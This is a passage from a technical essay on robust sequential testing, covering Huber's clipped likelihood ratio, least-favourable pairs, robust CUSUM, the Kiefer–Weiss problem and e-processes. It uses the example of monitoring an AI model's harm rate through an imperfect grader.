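Fauß and Zoubir (2015) note in *Old Bands, New Tracks* that the test stays the same if each observation follows a different member of the set. The observations can also depend on one another, as long as the distribution of each observation given the earlier ones stays in the set, because the comparison of percentiles works one step at a time. This covers a grader whose mistakes come in bursts, if its error stays within the permitted limit even during a burst.

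The pair's likelihood ratio also works as a bet in the gambler's game. The expected value of $\ell(X)$ is 1 under $Q_0$ and at most 1 under every other distribution in the null, because $\ell(X)$ tends to be smaller there. The product of the ratios is therefore a test supermartingale for the entire null, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ remains valid. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, observe that Huber did not explain how to set thresholds for a chosen α, and they extend such supermartingales to hypotheses that are composite even before any corruption.

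### Huber's clipped ratio

In Wald's test, one bad observation can outweigh all the others. Suppose the grader gives each response a harm score that is normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for a sound assistant and 1 for a failing one. A score of $x$ then multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e^{x-1/2}$. If a software error records a score of 10, the ratio grows by a factor of more than 13,000 and the alarm goes off. A false score of −10 divides the ratio by about 36,000 and could delay the detection of a real failure for a long time.

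Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed limiting each factor to the range between two constants $c'<c''$. He proved that this is the best possible repair for two kinds of neighbourhood around the idealised distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$.

In a contamination neighbourhood, a fraction ε of the observations comes from an arbitrary distribution $H$:

$$\mathcal P_j=\{(1-\varepsilon)P_j+\varepsilon H\},\qquad j=0,1.$$

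The least-favourable pair has the densities

$$q_0=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 & \text{if } p_1/p_0<c''\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p_1/c'' & \text{if } p_1/p_0\ge c''\end{cases}\qquad
q_1=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,p_1 & \text{if } p_1/p_0>c'\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,c'\,p_0 & \text{if } p_1/p_0\le c'.\end{cases}$$

Since both densities must integrate to 1, the constants solve

$$(1-\varepsilon)\left\{P_0\!\left[\tfrac{p_1}{p_0}<c''\right]+\tfrac{1}{c''}P_1\!\left[\tfrac{p_1}{p_0}\ge c''\right]\right\}=1,$$

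$$(1-\varepsilon)\left\{P_1\!\left[\tfrac{p_1}{p_0}>c'\right]+c'\,P_0\!\left[\tfrac{p_1}{p_0}\le c'\right]\right\}=1.$$

Dividing $q_1$ by $q_0$ gives exactly the clipped ratio:

$$\ell(x)=\max\left\{c',\ \min\left\{c'',\ \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right\}\right\}.$$

This pair is least favourable because of where its corrupted observations lie. For any threshold $t$ between $c'$ and $c''$, every distribution in the null gives the event $\ell<t$ a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)P_0(\ell<t)$, because it contains a share $1-\varepsilon$ of $P_0$. $Q_0$ gives the event exactly that probability, because all its corrupted observations lie where the ratio is at least $c''$, so no other distribution in the null makes $\ell\ge t$ more probable. Similarly, all the corruption in $Q_1$ lies where the ratio is at most $c'$, so no other distribution in the alternative makes $\ell\ge t$ less probable.

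For the harm scores with ε = 5%, the equations give $c''\approx2.59$ and $c'\approx0.39$. A single score can multiply the gambler's capital by at most 2.59, so she needs at least four scores to reach 20. Clipping also discards some genuine evidence. If the assistant is failing and no score is corrupt, her log capital grows by about 0.32 per response, compared with 0.50 for the unclipped ratio. In the worst case the neighbourhood allows, it grows by 0.26.

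Huber's other neighbourhood contains every distribution within a total-variation distance δ of the idealised one, which means that no event's probability changes by more than δ. Here the worst null distribution moves a probability of δ from observations with low ratios to observations with high ones, and the worst alternative moves δ the other way. Where $p_1/p_0$ exceeds $c''$, the pair's densities are

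$$q_0=\frac{p_0+p_1}{1+c''},\qquad q_1=c''q_0.$$

Where $p_1/p_0$ is below $c'$, the same formulas hold with $c'$ in place of $c''$, and between the two constants the densities stay as they were. The requirement that exactly δ moves at each end fixes the constants:

$$\int(p_1-c''p_0)^+=\delta(1+c''),\qquad \int(c'p_0-p_1)^+=\delta(1+c').$$

The result is again a clipped ratio. In *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Gül (2026) derives the pair when the two neighbourhoods have different radii.

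### An imperfect grader

Suppose again that each response is marked harmful or harmless, and that misgrading can shift the share marked harmful by up to 0.5 percentage points either way. A grader can cause a shift this large by wrongly flagging one in 200 harmless responses, or by missing one in six harmful responses from an assistant that fails 3% of the time.

With δ = 0.005, the equation for the upper constant becomes

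$$0.03-0.01\,c''=0.005\,(1+c''),$$

so $c''=5/3$. The other equation gives $c'\approx0.990$. These are the factors 2.5/1.5 and 97.5/98.5, which means that the least-favourable pair is 1.5% against 2.5%. A harmful mark now multiplies the ratio by 1.67 where it used to triple it. The KL divergence of 2.5% from 1.5% is

$$0.025\log\frac{2.5}{1.5}+0.975\log\frac{97.5}{98.5}\approx0.00282,$$

and a one-sided test at α = 5% needs about $3.00/0.00282\approx1{,}060$ responses on average in the worst case. With a perfect grader it needed 228.

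Ignoring the grader's possible errors can make false alarms much more likely than intended. If the grader wrongly flags some harmless responses from a sound assistant, so that 1.5% of its responses appear harmful, the ordinary test of 3% against 1%, designed to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm, eventually raises one with probability of about 31%.

| Largest shift in the observed rate | Least-favourable pair | Average responses, worst case | Average responses if the marks are correct |
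|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% and 3% | 228 | 228 |
| 0.25 points | 1.25% and 2.75% | 440 | 340 |
| 0.5 points | 1.5% and 2.5% | 1,060 | 550 |
| 0.75 points | 1.75% and 2.25% | 4,490 | 1,160 |
| 0.9 points | 1.9% and 2.1% | 28,900 | 2,930 |
| 1 point | 2% and 2% | no test works | no test works |

The figures are for an assistant with a true rate of 3% and ignore overshoot. At a shift of 1 point the two sets meet, so a sound assistant with an over-marking grader and a failing one with an under-marking grader can both show a rate of exactly 2%. They cannot then be told apart with any amount of data, so any test that limits false alarms to 5% must miss the failure at least 95% of the time.

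The clipped test causes little of this delay. By the lower bound in the third section, no test that limits false alarms to 5% at an observed rate of 1.5% can average fewer than 1,060 responses when the observed rate under failure is 2.5%. If the grader is accurate and the observed rate is 3%, the limit for any such test is about 507 responses, and the clipped test takes about 550. The delay comes mainly from not knowing how accurate the grader is. Hand-checking enough marks to reduce the possible shift from 0.5 to 0.25 points would cut the worst-case delay by more than half, which no change to the test could do.

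Allowing for over-marking requires more responses than allowing for the same amount of under-marking. If the grader can add 0.8 points but remove only 0.2, the pair is 1.8% against 2.8% and the test needs about 1,240 responses. With the limits exchanged, the pair is 1.2% against 2.2% and the test needs about 880. The false-alarm bound depends only on the over-marking limit, so it still holds if under-marking is worse than assumed, but the alarm comes later and may never come. For the pair 1.5% and 2.5%, the evidence stops growing when the observed rate drops below 1.96%, which happens if the grader misses more than about 35% of the harmful responses of an assistant whose true rate is 3%.

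The number of responses needed also depends on how the grader fails. Suppose a fault replaces 0.5% of all marks with arbitrary ones, regardless of the response's content. This is contamination with ε = 0.005. A sound assistant can still show a rate of nearly 1.5%, but a failing one cannot fall below 2.985%, because the fault affects only one in 200 of its harmful responses. The worst case then takes about 510 responses. The operator can use this smaller figure only if she has reason to believe that the errors are unrelated to content, which is not true of a grader that overlooks one particular kind of harm.

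### Which sets have a pair

With only two possible marks, every set of distributions is a set of rates, and the two closest rates form the pair (as long as all the null rates lie below all the alternative ones). Richer data are harder. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition, which uses the upper probability of an event $A$, the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to it:

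$$v(A)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}P(A).$$

A pair exists if each of the two sets consists of all the distributions that never exceed its own $v$, and if for all events $A$ and $B$

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

An upper probability with this property, together with some continuity conditions, is a 2-alternating capacity.

The condition looks abstract, but it reflects what the worst case has to achieve. The events "the ratio exceeds 2" and "the ratio exceeds 1" are nested, and $Q_0$ must give both of them the largest probability available in the null. Suppose that in some set a single distribution $P$ can always do this for two nested events, here $A\cap B$ and $A\cup B$. Then

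$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)=P(A\cup B)+P(A\cap B)=P(A)+P(B)\le v(A)+v(B),$$

which is the condition.

Huber's neighbourhoods satisfy it. For any nonempty event $A$, the upper probability is $(1-\varepsilon)P_0(A)+\varepsilon$ under contamination and $P_0(A)+\delta$ under total variation, capped at 1. Buja (1986) shows in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem* that any suitable concave function of $P_0(A)$ works as well. The original theorem required a continuity condition that even these neighbourhoods satisfy only on compact spaces, which excludes ordinary normal data. Buja also shows that one can always choose a different topology in which the condition holds, without changing the statistical problem.

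A promise about average severity shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the grader gives 0 for a harmless response, 1 for a minor harm and 2 for a severe one, and the developer promises an average of at most 0.02. Under the null, the rate of severe harms can reach 1% only if there are no minor ones, and the total rate of harms can reach 2% only if all of them are minor, so no single distribution reaches both limits. Even against one fully specified alternative, with 3% minor and 3% severe harms, there is no least-favourable pair. If severe harms had a higher likelihood ratio than minor ones, $Q_0$ would have to reach both limits. Otherwise, $Q_0$ would have to consist of 2% minor harms and no severe ones, but that would give severe harms an infinite ratio, and so a higher one than minor harms, which this case rules out. Gül notes that neighbourhoods that limit the KL divergence from an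 idealised distribution also lack a least-favourable pair in general.

Huber and Strassen call their condition "in a certain sense also necessary". Bednarski (1982) and *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) proved converses. The words "in a certain sense" are needed because two particular sets can have a least-favourable pair without satisfying the condition. For example, the normal distributions with mean at most 0 and those with mean at least 1 have such a pair because of their monotone likelihood ratio, although neither set contains all the distributions that its upper probability would permit.

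When a least-favourable pair exists, its two members are closer to each other than any other two distributions from the sets, whether measured by KL divergence, total-variation distance or any other f-divergence. This is why the worst-case speed of the clipped test matches the lower bound for all tests. This property also helps in finding the pair. Gül proves that any pair that works for finite samples must also solve a related problem about very large samples, which is often easier to solve. A solution to that problem is only a candidate until the two inequalities have been checked for a single observation. If they hold for one observation, they hold at every sample size.

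### The average length

A least-favourable pair determines the worst-case error probabilities, but not the worst-case average length of a two-sided test. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, no test with the same worst-case errors over the two sets can be shorter on average under $Q_0$ or $Q_1$. The test may take longer on average under some other distribution in the sets, and Huber gave examples in which it does.

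The imperfect grader gives a simple example. Suppose the monitor rejects at the first harmful mark and accepts after 50 harmless ones. This is Wald's test of 1.5% against 2.5% with thresholds of 1.01 and 0.601. The monitor reads 35 responses on average at an observed rate of 1.5%, and 44 at 0.5%, which is also in the null. A safer assistant takes longer to test on average because it triggers fewer false alarms, which often end this test early. The false-alarm probability at 1.5% is 53%, far too high for practical use.

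Quang (1985) showed in *Robust Sequential Testing* that this problem disappears in the limit where the two idealised distributions approach each other and the contamination around them shrinks at a matching rate, provided neither worst-case error exceeds one half. In this limit, Wald's test for Huber's pair has its largest average length at the pair, and no other test has a smaller worst case. Augustin and Pöhlmann (2001) report in *On Robust Sequential Analysis* that Huber obtained a similar result for fixed sets as the error probabilities go to zero. Neither result gives a guarantee for a particular test with 5% errors. Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018) show in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* that exact optimality requires worst-case distributions that change with the data.

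One-sided tests do not have this difficulty. They stop only when they raise an alarm, and higher ratios cannot delay the alarm. The comparison with shared random numbers then shows that no distribution in the alternative has a longer average delay than $Q_1$.

### Robust change detection

CUSUM is a repeated one-sided test, so the same reasoning applies to it. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009; journal version 2011) studies an operator who knows neither the distribution before the failure nor the one after it, only a set containing each. The paper calls the two inequalities for the pair "joint stochastic boundedness". If the sets satisfy them, CUSUM designed for $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ has the shortest worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion. The theorem also requires that every observation possible under some null distribution is possible under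 $Q_0$, and that the log likelihood ratio is continuous.

The proof rests on the fact that CUSUM has raised an alarm by response $N$ exactly when

$$\max_{1\le k\le n\le N}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n}\log\ell(X_i)\ \ge b.$$

The left side never falls when one of the ratios rises. While the assistant is sound, the alarm therefore tends to come earliest under $Q_0$, so a threshold that gives the required average run length under $Q_0$ gives at least that length under every distribution in the null. After a failure, the alarm tends to come latest under $Q_1$. Since CUSUM is optimal for the pair, no other rule that meets this requirement can have a shorter worst-case delay over the two sets.

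Lorden's criterion helps here because it takes the worst history before the failure, which depends only on which histories are possible and not on how likely they are. Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria average over the histories. If the assistant was safer before the failure than $Q_0$ assumes, the evidence is usually lower when the failure begins, so the average delay is longer than at the pair. Unnikrishnan and colleagues therefore proved their results for these two criteria only when the distribution before the failure is known.

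For the assistant with a perfect grader, a CUSUM threshold of about 4.2 gave an average run length of 10,000 responses and a worst-case delay of about 280. If the grader over-marks by 0.5 points, the same rule raises a false alarm about every 1,900 responses. CUSUM for the pair 1.5% and 2.5%, with a threshold of about 3.2, keeps the average run length at 10,000 or more despite such errors, but its worst-case delay is about 850 responses.

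Unnikrishnan and colleagues also compared robust CUSUM with the rule that maximises the likelihood ratio over the unknown failure. In their simulation, the data are normal with variance 1, and the mean rises from 0 to a value between 0.1 and 3. The least-favourable pair therefore has means 0 and 0.1. All three rules have an average run length of 1,000.

| Mean after the change | Robust CUSUM | Maximised likelihood ratio | CUSUM that knows the mean |
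|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 496 | 243 |
| 0.2 | 117 | 184 | 112 |
| 0.4 | 56 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 29 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 12 | 11 |

The figures are worst-case delays, rounded to whole observations. Robust CUSUM takes half as long as the maximised ratio to detect the smallest change, but almost twice as long when the mean rises to 1, because it is always tuned to the smallest change while the maximised ratio adapts to the size of the change. A maximised ratio or a mixture is often the better choice when the unknown quantity is a single number that can soon be estimated from the data. The robust rule is more attractive when the shape of the distribution is uncertain, because maximising over a large set of shapes can be very hard, while robust CUSUM still updates a single number after each observation.

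In another simulation, the mean rose from 0 to 1 and an unknown distribution contaminated a small share of the data. With 5% contamination, robust CUSUM took about 15 observations to detect the change, compared with 9 for a rule given the contaminating distribution. With 0.5% contamination, the delays were 11.3 and 10.4 observations.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) covers problems in which the monitor must also identify which of several failures has occurred. It uses a weaker ordering condition and obtains optimality only in the limit of rare false alarms. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) replaces the single distribution $Q_1$ with a sequence of least-favourable distributions, which allows for a failure that changes as it continues.

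## 1957–2021: bounding how long a robust test can run

The least-favourable pairs of the previous section limit how often a two-sided test is wrong, but not how long it takes to finish. The length matters when someone is waiting for the result, for example to release an update. Even with a perfect grader, Wald's test of 3% against 1% is slowest when the true rate is near 1.82%, where the log likelihood ratio has no drift and only random fluctuation can carry it to a threshold.

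At that rate, Wald's equation reads 0 = 0 and says nothing about the length, but a similar equation for squares does. When the steps average zero, $S_n^2$ grows on average by the variance of one step per response, so

$$E[S_N^2]=E[N]\,\mathrm{Var}(Z),\qquad E_{1.82\%}[N]\approx\frac{2.944^2}{0.0224}\approx 387.$$

The corresponding averages at 3% and 1% were 201 and 287. The exact peak is about 391, near a rate of 1.7%, where harmful responses are rarer than at 1.82% and the sum fluctuates less. Overshoot raises the average at 1.82% to about 440. Even ignoring overshoot, about one run in 20 lasts longer than 1,000 responses.

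With error rates of 5%, Wald's test needs fewer responses on average than the fixed sample of 493, even at its slowest. With error rates of 0.1%, it averages about 2,130 responses at the driftless rate, while a fixed sample needs about 1,740. *Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) gives a similar example with coins that show heads 80% or 20% of the time and error rates of about one in 10,000. If the coin is one of these two, Wald's test needs a third as many flips as the fixed sample. If the coin is fair, the test averages about four more flips than the fixed sample and takes more than 65 flips in about 5% of cases.

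### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

The optimality theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz covers only the two hypothesised rates. Yet between them, where either verdict is acceptable, a long test is hardest to justify. In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore asked for the test that solves

$$\min_{\text{tests}}\ \sup_p E_p[N]\quad\text{subject to the limits on }\alpha\text{ and }\beta.$$

Minimising a test's worst-case average length is hard to do directly because the success rate at which a test is slowest depends on the test. Kiefer and Weiss (1957), in *Some Properties of Generalized Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, studied the easier problem of minimising the average length at a single rate $p^*$ chosen in advance. A test that solves this easier problem also solves the original one if it is slowest at $p^*$. Any other test with the same error limits takes at least as long on average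 at $p^*$, so its worst case cannot be shorter. This argument works for symmetrical problems, such as testing a success rate of 1/3 against 2/3 with equal error limits.

The resulting test still compares the likelihood ratio with two thresholds, but these start further apart than Wald's and move towards each other as the test runs. The evidence needed for a verdict therefore falls over time, and the point where the thresholds meet sets the maximum number of observations.

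Exact solutions to the Kiefer–Weiss problem came slowly. According to *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021), Weiss solved two special cases with equal error limits in 1962, and neither was easy. Lai (1973), in *Optimal Stopping and Sequential Tests which Minimize the Maximum Expected Sample Size*, treated the mean of a normal distribution. Computers can now work backwards from a distant final observation to find the best decision at each earlier one. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports that, for success rates of 30% and 50% with errors of 5%, a test designed for the Kiefer–Weiss problem takes at most 45.2 observations on average, whatever the true rate. Wald's test averages up to 50.8 observations if its thresholds are tuned to the same errors, and up to 56.9 with the usual approximate thresholds.

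### Lorden's two one-sided tests

In *2-SPRT'S and The Modified Kiefer-Weiss Problem of Minimizing an Expected Sample Size* (1976), Gary Lorden presented a much simpler test that comes very close to the optimum. It combines two one-sided tests, both of which use the middle rate $p^*$ in the numerator of the likelihood ratio. In the assistant example, one tracks the ratio of 1.82% against 1%, and the other the ratio of 1.82% against 3%. The test ends when either ratio reaches its threshold. If the first ratio gets there first, the monitor rules out 1% and raises an alarm. If the second does, the monitor rules out 3% and accepts the null.

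Ville's inequality guarantees errors of at most 5% with thresholds of 20, but lower thresholds are enough. By the argument behind Wald's thresholds, an alarm threshold of $A$ gives

$$P_{1\%}(\text{alarm})\le\frac{1}{A}\,P_{1.82\%}(\text{alarm}).$$

An assistant at 1.82% sets off an alarm only about half the time, so the threshold can be reduced from 20 to about 10. With thresholds of 11, the false-alarm probability is about 3.6% and the miss probability is about 4.8%, almost the same as for Wald's test with thresholds of 19 and 1/19.

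After $n$ responses, this test raises an alarm if at least $3.94+0.0137n$ were harmful, and accepts if at most $0.0236n-4.70$ were. The two lines converge, so no run can last beyond about 800 responses.

| True rate | Wald's test | Lorden's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 297 | about 330 |
| 1.82% | about 440 | about 390 |
| 3% | about 230 | about 250 |

The figures are average numbers of responses and allow for overshoot. Lorden's test needs about 50 fewer responses at the middle rate and 20 to 35 more at the hypothesised rates.

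Lorden calculated that such tests are more than 99% efficient for normal data, whatever the permitted errors. The middle rate needs more careful tuning when the problem is not symmetric, but Huffman (1983), in *An Efficient Approximate Solution to the Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, came within 2% of the smallest possible worst-case expected sample size for testing the mean of exponentially distributed data.

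### When the worst distribution depends on the data

All these calculations assume that the true rate stays constant. The neighbourhoods of the previous section let the distribution change from one observation to the next. Allowing such changes does not raise the worst-case errors, but it can greatly prolong a two-sided test.

With success rates of 1/3 and 2/3 again, and thresholds of 32 and 1/32, the test ends when either successes or failures lead by five. An adversary who could set the success rate anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 before each observation would prolong the test by choosing 1/3 whenever successes are ahead and 2/3 whenever failures are ahead.

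| Source of the observations | Average length |
|---|---|
| Success rate 1/3 throughout, or 2/3 throughout | 14.1 |
| Success rate 1/2 throughout | 25 |
| 1/3 when successes lead, 2/3 when failures lead | 109 |
| Success and failure in strict alternation | never ends |

No single distribution produces the 109. Fauß and colleagues explain that a two-sided test can end at either threshold, so the most effective way to delay it is to push the sum away from whichever threshold is nearer. Huber's pair is fixed in advance, so it cannot change direction as the sum moves.

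The last row of the table is their example of an infinite worst case, a deterministic process that alternates between two observations. One raises the log likelihood ratio by less than the distance to the upper threshold and the other lowers it again, so it never reaches either threshold. The proof that Wald's test stops with probability one does not apply, because it assumes independent observations. Similarly, if each of the assistant's harmful responses is followed by 54 harmless ones, or occasionally 53, the log likelihood ratio stays between the thresholds forever.

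### Recomputing the worst case after every observation

Fauß, Poor and Zoubir published a test in 2018, and revised the paper in 2020, that takes such an adversary into account. The designer specifies three sets of distributions: $\mathcal P_0$ for the null, $\mathcal P_1$ for the alternative, and a set $\mathcal P_N$ over which she wants to limit the average length. $\mathcal P_N$ can be one of the hypotheses, both together or every distribution there is. The test minimises

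$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P_N}E_P[N]+\lambda_0\sup_{P\in\mathcal P_0}P(\text{false alarm})+\lambda_1\sup_{P\in\mathcal P_1}P(\text{miss}),$$

where $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ state how many observations it is worth to avoid each error.

The test keeps three running numbers, $z_N$, $z_0$ and $z_1$. Each is the likelihood of the data so far under the current worst case from one of the sets. Stopping now costs $\lambda_0z_0$ if the verdict is an alarm and $\lambda_1z_1$ if it is acceptance. The lowest achievable cost ρ therefore satisfies

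$$\rho(z_N,z_0,z_1)=\min\Big\{\lambda_0z_0,\ \lambda_1z_1,\ z_N+\sup_{p_N,p_0,p_1}\int\rho\big(z_Np_N(x),z_0p_0(x),z_1p_1(x)\big)\,dx\Big\}.$$

The third term is the cost of taking another observation when its distributions are the least informative that the sets permit. The integral is large when the three distributions are similar, because the next observation then provides little information. The weight of each distribution depends on the $z$'s, and therefore on the evidence so far.

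The designer computes the function ρ once, before the test begins. Before each observation, the program finds the three distributions that maximise the integral. If the loss from stopping is no greater than the loss from continuing, it stops with the verdict that has the smaller loss. Otherwise it reads the observation, multiplies each $z$ by the probability of that observation under the distribution just found, and repeats these steps. The slopes of ρ give the worst-case length and errors, so the designer can choose $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ to meet given error limits without trial runs.

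Fauß and colleagues prove that the test is exactly optimal, without requiring small errors or large samples. The observations may depend on one another if the program can track the dependence through a state it updates at each step. Worst-case distributions must also exist, which is guaranteed when the sets are compact. The sets need not satisfy Huber and Strassen's condition, so the method can handle the previous section's promise about average severity, which has no least-favourable pair.

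### Two numerical examples

The first example resembles monitoring. Each observation is a number between −1 and 1. If the system is sound, all values are equally likely. In one type of failure, low values are more common, but the exact density is uncertain and may lie anywhere between $0.19e^{-2x}+0.1$ and $0.19e^{-2x}+0.3$. The other type is the mirror image, with high values more common. The test has to choose among the three states with errors of 1%, using as few observations as possible on average when the system is sound. Fauß and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on data from the worst-case distributions, which they recalculated at every step.

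| True state | Wrong verdicts | Average observations |
|---|---|---|
| Failure towards low values | 0.78% | 25.5 |
| Failure towards high values | 1.17% | 26.8 |
| Sound | 0.96% | 36.0 |

The error rate of 1.17% is a little above the target, but chance can explain the gap in 10,000 runs. At the start, the worst-case densities of the two failures overlap around zero, so values there are not evidence for one failure over the other. Once the evidence strongly favours a sound system, both densities shift as much probability as possible to the ends of the range, where a value would otherwise be the clearest sign of failure.

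The second example limits the test's average length over every possible process, including the alternating sequence. Each observation is a count from 0 to 7, like the number of switches that are on in a set of seven. Under one hypothesis, each switch keeps its position from one observation to the next with probability 75%. Under the other, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, regardless of its last position. This is therefore a test for dependence over time, again with error probabilities of 1%.

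In 10,000 runs under each hypothesis, the test wrongly rejected dependence 0.77% of the time and independence 0.98% of the time. It needed an average of 63.5 observations for dependent data and 34.5 for independent data. It needed about 74.7 under the worst-case process, for which Wald's test might never finish. A fixed sample of 75 observations also has error rates close to 1%. Compared with that sample, the robust test in this example was 15% shorter on average for dependent data, 54% shorter for independent data, and about the same length under the worst-case process.

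### What the guarantee costs

Fauß and colleagues asked whether the near-match between 74.7 and 75 was a coincidence. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) largely answers this question for independent data. If the limit on a test's average length must hold for every distribution, it must hold for each single sequence, because a distribution can put all its probability on one sequence. A test with deterministic stopping can therefore never exceed the limit, and the best such test reads a fixed sample of that size.

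A test that stops at random can do slightly better. When further observations are unlikely to change the decision, it either stops or, with some probability, continues with a larger allowance of observations. For success rates of 1/3 and 2/3 and an average of 20 observations, this reduces the sum of the two error probabilities from about 13% to 11%. But the optimal test has the same average length on every sequence, so it is no faster when one of the hypotheses is true. One of 100,000 simulated runs took 2,150 observations. A limit that covers every possible process therefore loses most of the benefit of sequential testing, and a designer who can rule out some processes should do so.

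Computation is the more immediate obstacle. For the example with three states, Fauß and colleagues had to store ρ on a grid of 301 by 301 points, and every additional hypothesis adds a dimension. Their method for finding ρ converged within five rounds in both examples, but they have no proof that it always does. In their 2021 overview of robust detection, they write that the complexity soon becomes prohibitive beyond "simple toy examples", and that the tests need more research before they are useful in practice. By then they had published faster algorithms for both halves of the calculation. I would use the test as a benchmark for simpler methods rather than deploy it.

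The simplest method, which Wald himself proposed, is to set a maximum number of observations. Fauß and Poor call the truncated test an excellent choice in practice, though it does not solve any stated optimisation problem. Suppose the monitor runs Wald's test of 3% against 1% and accepts the null if it has no verdict after 1,000 responses. The limit holds for every sequence of marks, including those from a faulty grader. Accepting the null at that point cannot add false alarms, and with independent responses it raises the miss probability by only about 0.1 percentage points. The operator can instead report a run that ends without a verdict as undecided. Such a run contains between 16 and 20 harmful responses, so the observed rate is inside the indifference zone.

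## 2019–2026: composite tests without a least-favourable pair

The promise of an average severity score of at most 0.02 (0 for a harmless response, 1 for a minor harm and 2 for a severe one) had no least-favourable pair. For a one-sided test, a simple bet solves the problem anyway. Suppose a failing assistant produces 3% minor and 3% severe harms. After a response with score $x$, the gambler's capital changes by the factor

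$$E(x)=1+2.30\,(x-0.02).$$

A harmless response multiplies her capital by 0.954, a minor harm by 3.26 and a severe one by 5.56. If the average score is $m$, the expected factor is $1+2.30\,(m-0.02)$, which is at most 1 if the developer keeps the promise, regardless of the mix of harms. Her capital is therefore a test supermartingale for the whole null. If the assistant fails as described, the log of her capital grows by an average of 0.0426 per response and passes log 20 after about 70 responses on average, ignoring overshoot.

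### E-variables and e-processes

The factor $E(x)$ is an e-variable, a nonnegative random variable whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. A single e-variable gives a fixed-sample test that rejects when it reaches $1/\alpha$, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most $\alpha$ under the null. If the gambler picks an e-variable before each response, using only earlier data, the running product of these e-variables is a test supermartingale.

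An e-process weakens the supermartingale condition. It is a nonnegative process $E_n$ with

$$E_P[E_\tau]\le 1\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau\text{ and every }P\text{ in the null.}$$

The threshold $1/\alpha$ still works. Let $T$ be the first time at which the process reaches $1/\alpha$. Since $T$ is a stopping time,

$$1\ge E_P[E_T]\ge\frac1\alpha\,P(T<\infty).$$

An e-process may grow in expectation after some histories, which a supermartingale may not. The e-process's expected value when the monitor stops, calculated before any data arrive, must still be at most 1 whatever the stopping rule.

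Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020, builds an e-process for almost any null:

$$E_n=\frac{\text{probability of the data under the alternative}}{\text{largest probability of the data under any }P\text{ in the null}}.$$

The numerator may be a mixture over many alternatives or a plug-in estimate from past data. For any fixed $P$ in the null, the ratio with $P$ alone in the denominator is a test martingale under $P$. The actual denominator is the maximum over the null, which is at least as large, so $E_n$ never exceeds that martingale and its expected value under $P$ at any stopping time is at most 1. This makes $E_n$ an e-process. Maximising the denominator can only understate the evidence, but the generalised likelihood ratio also maximises the numerator, which inflates it.

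Universal inference thus runs a separate game against each null distribution and reports a value that never exceeds the smallest capital across those games. According to *Testing exchangeability*, every e-process is similarly bounded above by an e-process that equals the minimum of a family of martingales, one for each null distribution.

### The closest null distribution

The number 2.30 in the severity bet comes from the reverse information projection. This is the distribution $P^*$ in the null with the smallest KL divergence from the alternative $Q$ to it. For a limit on the average score, the projection has the form

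$$P^*(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{1+\lambda(x-0.02)},$$

and 2.30 is the nonzero λ for which these probabilities add up to 1. The projection has 0.92% minor harms and 0.54% severe ones, an average of exactly 0.02. The gambler's factor is the likelihood ratio $Q(x)/P^*(x)$.

No valid bet grows faster against this failure. If $X$ is any other e-variable, then

$$E_Q\!\left[\frac{X}{E}\right]=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{X(x)}{E(x)}=\sum_x P^*(x)\,X(x)\le 1,$$

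because $P^*$ belongs to the null. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so the expected log of $X/E$ is at most zero. The 70 responses therefore match the general lower bound for one-sided tests.

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, turned this inequality into a definition. They call an e-variable $X^*$ the numeraire if it is strictly positive and $E_Q[X/X^*]\le1$ for every other e-variable $X$. (In finance, a numeraire is the unit used to price everything else.) They proved that a numeraire exists for any null and any alternative consisting of one distribution $Q$, with no conditions on either. Dividing $Q$ by the numeraire gives a measure $P^*$, which equals the reverse information projection whenever the assumptions behind the older definition hold. The total probability of $P^*$ can be less than 1, for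 example when the null allows outcomes that the alternative rules out.

$P^*$ has to meet a weaker condition in the projection than in a least-favourable pair, where it would have to make high likelihood ratios as probable as the null permits at every threshold. Here $P^*$ gives severe harms a probability of 0.54%, although the null allows 1%. The projection still keeps the expected factor at or below 1, which is all a one-sided test needs, but it doesn't provide the worst-case error probabilities of a two-sided Wald test.

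When the projection lies in the null, as it does here, the numeraire is also at least as large as the universal inference value for the same alternative on every record. Universal inference divides by the maximum probability of the data over the null, and the numeraire divides by the probability under $P^*$, which cannot exceed that maximum. After 100 responses with three minor and three severe harms, both methods give 71. With five minor harms and one severe one, the numeraire gives 24 and universal inference gives 5.7, because a null distribution with more minor and fewer severe harms fits that record better than $P^*$ does.

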